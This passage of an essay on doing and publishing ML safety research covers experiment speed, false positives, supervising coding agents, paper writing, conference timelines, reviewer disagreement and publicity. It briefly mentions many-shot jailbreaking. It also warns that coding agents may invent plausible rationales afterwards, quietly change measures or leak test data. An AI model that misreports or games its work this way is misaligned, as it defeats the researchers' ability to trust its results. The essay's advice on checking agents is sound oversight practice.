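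The mentor who often became first author ran the core experiment alone in a week or two, then used the result to recruit people for the rest. Mukobi recommends making newcomers a concrete offer that states the results so far, the experiments and sections they would take on, the likely hours, and their place in the author order. Such an offer is fair to newcomers, and running the core experiment first tests the idea before it takes up anyone else's time.

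### Perez's case for speed

Perez emphasises speed more than Mukobi does. He roughly attributes 70% of what makes a strong collaborator to getting ideas to work quickly (45% for fast implementation and 25% for making things work) and 20% to setting the direction. These weights apply to LLM experiments under his supervision, where he often chooses the direction for junior people, so someone working alone needs to give direction much more weight.

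Mukobi tries the easiest method first. He starts in an ordinary chat window, sending 10 to 100 messages and rewording the prompt when the model makes mistakes. If that isn't enough, he adds a few ideal examples to the prompt, and then as many as will fit. He then tries best-of-N sampling, where the model produces several answers and a scoring system picks the best. He changes the model itself only after that, first by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on good answers. Reinforcement learning, which trains it on scores for its own answers, is generally a last resort because it is slow and needs complicated code.

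Perez keeps frequent experiments under about 16 hours so that he can run one overnight and use the results to plan the next day's experiments. To save time, he uses smaller models and cuts the test set to 1,000 examples or even 300, the lowest number he recommends. If a model gets half the answers right, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 300 examples and 3 with 1,000. Either size is enough to detect a jump from 50% to 70%, but not to rank two methods that differ by two points.

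*Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (Hughes and Perez, January 2025) explains when to slow down. In "de-risk mode", a researcher works in a notebook, a document that mixes code and results, and doesn't worry about tidy code. Perez does about 75% of his work this way. He first tested many-shot jailbreaking, an attack on a model's safeguards, with about 50 lines of code. Once an idea looks promising and the experiments get bigger, the team switches to "extended project mode", with structured code, tests and reviews by colleagues. The switch often exposes bugs, and a single bug can force a team to repeat weeks of experiments if it isn't caught early.

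They also list questions to ask before a run: whether it is the highest priority, what result you expect, whether learning that result would be useful, and whether you are changing too many things at once. This list is easier to apply in daily work than Mukobi's general advice to ask pointed questions.

### False until proven otherwise

Trying many ideas quickly also produces more false successes. Perez says the fifth or twentieth idea on a list may be the first that works. But if all twenty ideas are useless and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

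Suppose instead that one idea in twenty works, and that a quick test detects a working idea 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 ideas, 50 work and 40 of those pass. Of the 950 that don't work, about 48 (5%) pass anyway, so fewer than half of the apparent successes are real. If the researcher repeats the test on fresh data, 32 of the 40 real successes pass again but only two or three of the false ones do, so about 93% of the remaining successes are real. These numbers are invented, but they show why researchers can search quickly and still be rigorous, as long as they retest the ideas that pass.

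Nanda tells newcomers to treat every research result as false until proven otherwise, and to be most suspicious of exciting ones. They can still work quickly at first. *My Research Process* separates exploration from understanding. During exploration, the aim is to gain information quickly, and a false belief does little harm for a while. During understanding, the researcher tries hard to break a specific hypothesis. Nanda estimates, from impression rather than a count, that at least half of all papers are basically useless because the researchers weren't sceptical enough. The error he describes, never testing a simple, boring explanation of the results, is fairly common.

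One of his examples is RMU, a method for making a model unlearn things. Its developers thought it worked because they had found a meaningful direction in the model's internal activity, but later researchers found that a random direction worked just as well if they made it large enough. Replacing the clever part of a method with something random is often a quick experiment. Nanda also recommends tuning the simple alternative as much as one's own method, and publishing randomly chosen examples instead of only the best.

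Quick tests can also make good ideas look bad. A commenter on the post by Hughes and Perez warned against giving up on fine-tuning before trying at least 1,000 training examples and several learning rates, which control the size of each training step. Mukobi encourages people to invalidate ideas with little effort but doesn't mention this risk. Even a quick test should be able to detect the effect if it exists.

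### Working with coding agents

When Mukobi wrote his guide, AI tools helped him write code, but he still ran the experiments himself. In January 2025, Hughes and Perez considered an AI-assisted editor essential, but found that Devin, a $500-a-month autonomous agent, could get stuck using the wrong version of Python.

A year later Andy Hall of Stanford released the results of using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to extend old papers in empirical social science. Hall writes in Marginal Revolution's *Andy Hall advice on AI and economic research* (2026) that the agent planned the work, collected data from the web, ran the regressions and wrote up the findings in about 45 minutes, though it also made some "interesting mistakes".

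A researcher in ML safety can now describe an experiment, give an agent access to a rented computer and come back to a finished report. The agent writes the code, starts the machine, restarts failed runs and draws the plots. The researcher still has to choose the question and decide what would count as an answer. The Transmitter's *How to collaborate with AI* describes a similar division of labor in neuroscience, in which people turn a hard question into proposals that a computer can score, and the AI improves them by trial and error.

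Mukobi's early steps become more useful when an agent runs the experiments. The researcher can put the pointed question, the prediction and the comparison in the agent's instructions, which then serve as a simple preregistration. The notebook gives the agent the background it needs. The agent can record what it did and the results, but the researcher should write down the reasons for the run beforehand, because an agent can easily produce a plausible reason afterwards.

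Reviewing now takes much of the time that coding used to take. It helps to ask the agent for reports that give the result first, then the method, then the interpretation. For an important result, the researcher can ask for one short program that reproduces the main finding, read all of it and run it. They should also look at randomly chosen outputs and check that the agent used the intended model and data, kept test questions out of the training set and didn't change the measure without saying so. In 2025 Nanda advised people to rewrite key experiments by hand if an AI had written most of the code. That is still the safest check for a central claim, though a short program that the researcher fully understands may be enough for smaller ones.

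Nobody can check every exploratory run this thoroughly, so it is reasonable to wait until other work depends on a result. But nobody builds on an experiment that found nothing, so if a bug hid a real effect, the bug goes uncaught and the idea is dropped. One remedy is to include in every batch a case where the answer is already known. If the agent's code misses a known effect, its other negative results are unreliable.

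Agents also make false successes more common because they make it easier to try many ideas. If a researcher tests a hundred useless ideas at the 5% significance level, about five will appear to work, and the agent may write a fluent explanation for each. The researcher should therefore keep a record of every attempt and repeat the promising ones on fresh data. Mukobi's limit of one or two main projects still makes sense, even though agents could run experiments for ten, because one person can't check the results of ten projects properly.

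## Writing, submitting and publicising a paper

Mukobi thinks people don't communicate the value of their work enough, but his own advice on writing takes up only a few lines. He tells researchers to write clearly and simply, ask people they trust for feedback early and often, and notice how other authors structure their papers. He adds that most PhD programmes don't prioritise teaching this, so people who learn it can stand out. Otherwise, he links to other people's work, including a University of Chicago lecture and a critique of the field's bad habits.

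### Writing for readers who can stop

The lecture is Larry McEnerney's *The Craft of Writing Effectively*, which has been online since at least 2020. McEnerney, then director of the university's writing programme, points out that students write for teachers, whose job is to read to the end, while researchers write for colleagues, who stop when a text is no use to them. School teaches people to explain things to prove that they understand them, but a paper has to change what its readers think about something they already care about.

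McEnerney therefore wants writers to open with a problem instead of background or definitions. In such a problem, something in the readers' current view doesn't fit, which he calls an instability, and they lose something if it stays that way. He compares two versions of a biology proposal with much the same content. The weaker one lists facts, while the stronger one uses "nonetheless", "however" and "anomaly" to signal an instability, and "widely" and "accepted" to show that a community holds the view. He recommends that writers spend 15 minutes a week circling such words in articles from their own field.

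A weak opening in ML safety might be "We study refusal in five language models." A stronger (invented) one would be "Developers rely on refusal training to prevent misuse. However, in five models it fails when the user switches language." The second makes clear who has a problem and why it matters.

The technique is easy to abuse. A writer who takes "widely accepted" from a word list may not have checked whether it is true. McEnerney sums up his programme's advice as finding the people with power in a community and giving them what they want, and he concedes that this raises ethical problems. In ML those people include reviewers, and changes that please them can make a paper worse.

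### Four bad habits

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes four such faults. One is presenting speculation as explanation. The inventors of batch normalization, a technique that helps networks train, said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift". They never defined the term precisely enough to test the claim, but later authors repeated it as fact.

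Another fault is hiding where an improvement comes from. Authors change several things at once and report a better result without running an ablation study, in which they would remove the changes one at a time to see which mattered. Researchers who re-examined a series of published gains in language modelling found that the gains came from better tuning. A design hardly modified since 1997 beat the newer ones when it was tuned as carefully.

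"Mathiness" is mathematics that impresses more than it clarifies. The paper that introduced Adam, a popular training algorithm, includes a theorem about convex problems, which are simpler than training a neural network. Other researchers later showed that the proof was wrong, yet Adam works well in practice. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague telling him that a paper needed more equations because reviewers take them as a sign of depth.

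The last fault is misleading language. ML researchers use "reading comprehension" to mean accuracy on particular datasets, but a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions in one of them. Safety researchers risk misleading readers in the same way with words such as "deception" and "honesty".

Lipton and Steinhardt's essay makes a good checklist for a draft, but it doesn't measure how common these faults are in the field. They chose their examples by hand, some from their own papers, and only speculate that the faults are increasing.

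### One idea, a few claims

Neel Nanda's later guide, *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), is more useful to someone with results but no draft than any of Mukobi's links. Nanda recommends building a paper around one to three specific claims that form a single narrative, since readers rarely remember more than a few sentences. In his process, authors first write down each claim, why it matters and the one to three experiments that best support it. They then ask how the claim could be wrong even if the evidence is right. After that they expand the list into an outline, then draft figures and finally prose, getting feedback at each stage.

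The evidence determines how strong a claim can be. One trustworthy example supports "this can happen" but not "this usually happens". Nanda also suggests, only half joking, spending about equal time on the abstract, the introduction, the figures and the rest of the paper, because many readers stop early. He advises starting to write a month before the deadline.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has won several best paper awards, is stricter. His *How to win a best paper award* (Carlini, 2026) allows exactly one idea per paper. In practice his advice is close to Nanda's, because Nanda wants a paper's claims to share a theme and Carlini lets several experiments support the idea. They differ more on conclusion sections, which Nanda often finds useless. Carlini agrees that most are bad, since authors repeat the abstract in the past tense, but he wants a conclusion to tell readers why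 the result matters. He often drafts the best-case conclusion before doing any research and drops the project if he can only restate the results, which is a tougher test than Mukobi's early slideshow.

Carlini credits clear writing for the influence of his membership inference paper, which is about working out whether a given item was in a model's training data. Researchers still cite it, although its exact method no longer matters much. Nobody can tell how much of the paper's influence is due to the writing, and Carlini attributes a lot of his success to luck.

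### Writing advice for AI tools

People now give this advice to AI tools too. On 11 January 2026, the GitHub user max-andr posted *Comprehensive ML Paper Writing Guide*, a file of instructions for Claude compiled from public advice by Nanda, Perez, Steinhardt and the AI researcher Jakob Foerster. Another set of instructions, Orchestra Research's *Research Paper Writing*, comes preinstalled in the AI agent Hermes. A third, skills.sh's *ML Paper Writing for Top AI Conferences*, tells Claude to deliver a complete first draft when it is confident about the paper's contribution.

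The max-andr file garbles some of the advice it condenses. Nanda trusts a result more if the researchers predicted it before running the experiment. The file reverses this, treating results as more impressive if they were obtained before the claim was formulated. It also recommends hedging claims when the evidence is weak, but later advises almost always dropping hedge words. It lists "however" as a word to remove, although McEnerney wants writers to add it. Anyone who uses such a file should read the original guides first. Nanda finds AI drafts useful against writer's block but tells authors not to copy them into the paper.

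### A paper finished in June

Mukobi writes that NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML are spaced so that researchers can always prepare for the next one. The conferences' published dates, along with ICML's review and decision dates from AI Scholar's *ICML 2026*, show that the cycle is tight.

| Conference | Paper due | Reviews | Decision | Time until the next deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 24 Sept 2025 | 11 Nov 2025 | 22 Jan 2026 | 6 days (ICML paper) |
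| ICML 2026 | 28 Jan 2026 | 24 Mar 2026 | 30 Apr 2026 | 6 days (NeurIPS paper) |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 22 July 2026 | 24 Sept 2026 | 1 day (ICLR paper) |
| ICLR 2027 | 25 Sept 2026 | 5 Nov 2026 | 16 Dec 2026 | 29 days (ICML abstract) |

Authors who wait for a rejection before revising will usually miss the next conference or resubmit much the same paper. ICLR's 2027 abstract deadline, for example, was 18 September, six days before NeurIPS announced its decisions. Authors should start revising when the reviews arrive, about five to ten weeks before the decision. Deadlines are also worth checking on more than one page, because ICLR's author guidelines gave 11 and 16 September for the abstract and paper, while its call for papers gave 18 and 25 September.

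A team that finished a paper in mid-June 2026 would have missed the NeurIPS deadline by about six weeks. It could still post a preprint immediately, send a short version to one of the NeurIPS workshops on 12 and 13 December, and submit the full paper to ICLR in September.

If ICLR rejects the paper on 16 December, the team could submit it to ICML, whose abstract deadline is 14 January 2027. They could also try an ICLR workshop, whose suggested deadline is 1 February. If ICML accepts the paper, they will present it in Rio de Janeiro in August 2027, more than 13 months after finishing it. As Mukobi says, anyone interested will have read the preprint by then.

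Mukobi suggests *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that accepts submissions all year, for people whose work doesn't fit a conference deadline. Its reviewers mainly ask whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested, so it suits careful work that isn't strikingly new. The team would have to choose between TMLR and ICLR, because neither considers papers under review elsewhere.

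Replications have also become easier to publish. NeurIPS (2026) made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, long the main venue for such studies, an official track on an experimental basis. Mukobi recommends replicating papers only as practice, but beginners might now also be able to publish their replications.

### How much reviewers disagree

Mukobi tells authors not to worry about rejection, because agreement between ML reviewers is "abysmal". NeurIPS has tested reviewer agreement twice by having two committees judge the same papers independently.

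In 2014 the NeurIPS organisers sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two committees, and 166 papers completed the process. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that both committees accepted 22 of these papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, describe a repeat of the test with 882 papers, when the conference was more than five times as large. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%.

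The two committees of 2021 accepted 206 and 195 papers and agreed on only 99 acceptances. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time, but when one rejected a paper, the other accepted it only 15% of the time. Rejection was much more consistent than acceptance, so authors shouldn't expect to get a weak paper in just by resubmitting it.

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of each 2014 score reflected the paper and how much reflected the individual reviewer. After they corrected for reviewers who were generally harsh or generous, the split was about half and half. In their model, two reviewers' scores for the same paper have a correlation of 0.5, which is poor but not terrible.

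They then compared scores with citations seven years later. Among accepted papers they found no significant correlation (0.05, with a standard error of about the same size), but among rejected papers, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. They conclude that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at recognising the best. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and a correlation is harder to find among accepted papers because their scores differ less.

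Authors can therefore worry less about a rejection with mixed scores than about one where every reviewer found the same flaw. Most of Carlini's award-winning papers were rejected at least once, and one was rejected four times. He thinks that the revisions helped and that reviewers needed time to accept unusual ideas.

### What AI has changed

Both experiments took place before reviewers had ChatGPT. NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and 21,575 in 2025. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, classified about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-written. Such detectors make mistakes, so the figure is an estimate.

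ICLR (2026) required people to disclose any use of LLMs and held them responsible for what they submitted. It enforced this mainly by flagging reviews that an LLM had probably written and by looking for references to papers that don't exist. Reviewers who posted very poor reviews with false claims or invented references risked having their own papers rejected without review. Authors who break the rules on LLMs risk the same penalty, so anyone who lets an AI draft a related work section needs to check every reference.

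Conferences are also trying to limit the number of papers and find enough reviewers. In 2026, ICML expected authors to nominate a qualified co-author as a reviewer for each paper they submitted, with some exceptions, and required anyone with four or more papers to help run the review process. For 2027, ICLR allows each person at most one paper on which no author qualifies as a reviewer. Newcomers who want to submit more need an experienced co-author, which is another reason to follow Mukobi's advice about finding a mentor.

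Posting a preprint has changed less. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting survey articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. The rule doesn't affect experimental papers, but a beginner can no longer post a literature review there as an easy first publication. First-time authors may also need an endorsement from an established author.

The AI-written reviews also weaken Mukobi's exercise of predicting reviews on OpenReview. Those who want to learn how researchers think would do better to practise on papers from 2022 or earlier.

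### Rushed papers and "playing the game"

Mukobi thinks a paper should ideally be finished by the deadline, but that it is also fine, and "sometimes optimal", to submit a rushed version, improve it before the reviews come back and then show reviewers the better one. He also warns against "playing the game", by which he means sending shoddy papers to many places just to collect publications.

The two pieces of advice are compatible if the rush affects only the presentation or the extra experiments. Authors had 11 weeks between submission and reviews at NeurIPS 2026, and about six at ICLR 2027, which is enough time to add a model or improve the figures. It is better to check that the main result is real before submitting, because if it turns out to be false, several reviewers will have wasted hours on it.

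A rushed paper can also hurt its authors more than it used to. ICLR has always revealed authors' names at the end of the process, even on rejected papers, and its 2027 organisers consider the policy especially valuable now that AI makes papers easy to produce. Newcomers without a qualified co-author would also use up their only submission. They should wait for ICML unless they have already checked the central result and would be happy for a future employer to read the submitted version.

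Mukobi thinks tailoring work to get it published probably makes sense only for people who need a few publications to get into graduate school or another role that values credentials. Nanda agrees that first-author papers at top conferences can help a career, especially the first one or two, although he thinks respected work matters more in AI safety. As a compromise, Nanda suggests doing the best science possible for most of the project and making the paper conference-friendly at the end. Authors can undo any changes that made the paper worse before they post the preprint.

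PhD applicants need to plan well ahead. The team that finished in June would get ICLR's decision on 16 December, a day after applications to many doctoral programmes typically close. Their applications could include the preprint and possibly a workshop acceptance, but not a conference acceptance. A strong reference from a co-author may help them more. Applicants for jobs at safety organisations have even less reason to pursue publications, since employers told MATS that they learned more from having worked with someone than from publications.

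### Getting people to read it

Mukobi writes that most of a paper's impact now comes from the preprint, a Twitter thread and messages to relevant researchers. He also says that publicity accounts for most of the "Shapley value" of the impact. In game theory, a contributor's Shapley value is the average of what they add to a joint result over every order in which the contributors could join. Suppose a paper has an impact of 1 with publicity and an impact of a without it, and publicity has no impact without a paper. Publicity adds 1 − a if it comes second and nothing if it comes first, so its share is (1 − a)/2, which is at most half. Mukobi was presumably speaking loosely, and a good paper does achieve little if nobody hears about it.

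Several studies have tested whether tweets bring citations. *Tweets to Citations* (Weissburg, Arora and colleagues, 2024) looked at more than 8,000 ML papers shared by two popular Twitter accounts. The shared papers had median citation counts two to three times those of similar papers that the accounts had not shared. But the people who run the accounts pick papers that look promising, and matching papers on topic and date can't correct for that.

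Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random which papers to tweet. In *Does Tweeting Improve Citations?*, Luc, Archer and colleagues (2021) did this with 112 articles on heart and chest surgery. After a year, the tweeted articles had gained 3.1 citations on average and the others 0.7. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) reported a larger trial in the life sciences. They tweeted 110 articles and compared them with 440 others from the same journals and months. Downloads rose sharply at first, but after three years the tweeted articles had only 7% to 12% more citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

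Tweets clearly bring attention, but the evidence that they bring citations is mixed. None of these experiments tested an author's own thread about a new ML preprint. A thread could matter more in ML, because a preprint by an unknown author may have no audience, while journal articles already have one. A thread is worth the hour or two it takes to write, but it probably won't do much for someone with 50 followers.

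Writing to individual researchers is probably a better use of a beginner's time, though the evidence is only anecdotal. After a talk, Carlini asked the cryptographer Adi Shamir whether his work could be extended in a particular direction. Shamir didn't know how, so Carlini spent the next 12 hours on a partial solution and emailed it to him. This led to a joint paper, which won the award that the essay's title refers to. Few people can do that in a day, but anyone with a new preprint can write to the five or ten researchers whose work it extends or contradicts and tell each of them which result is relevant to their work.
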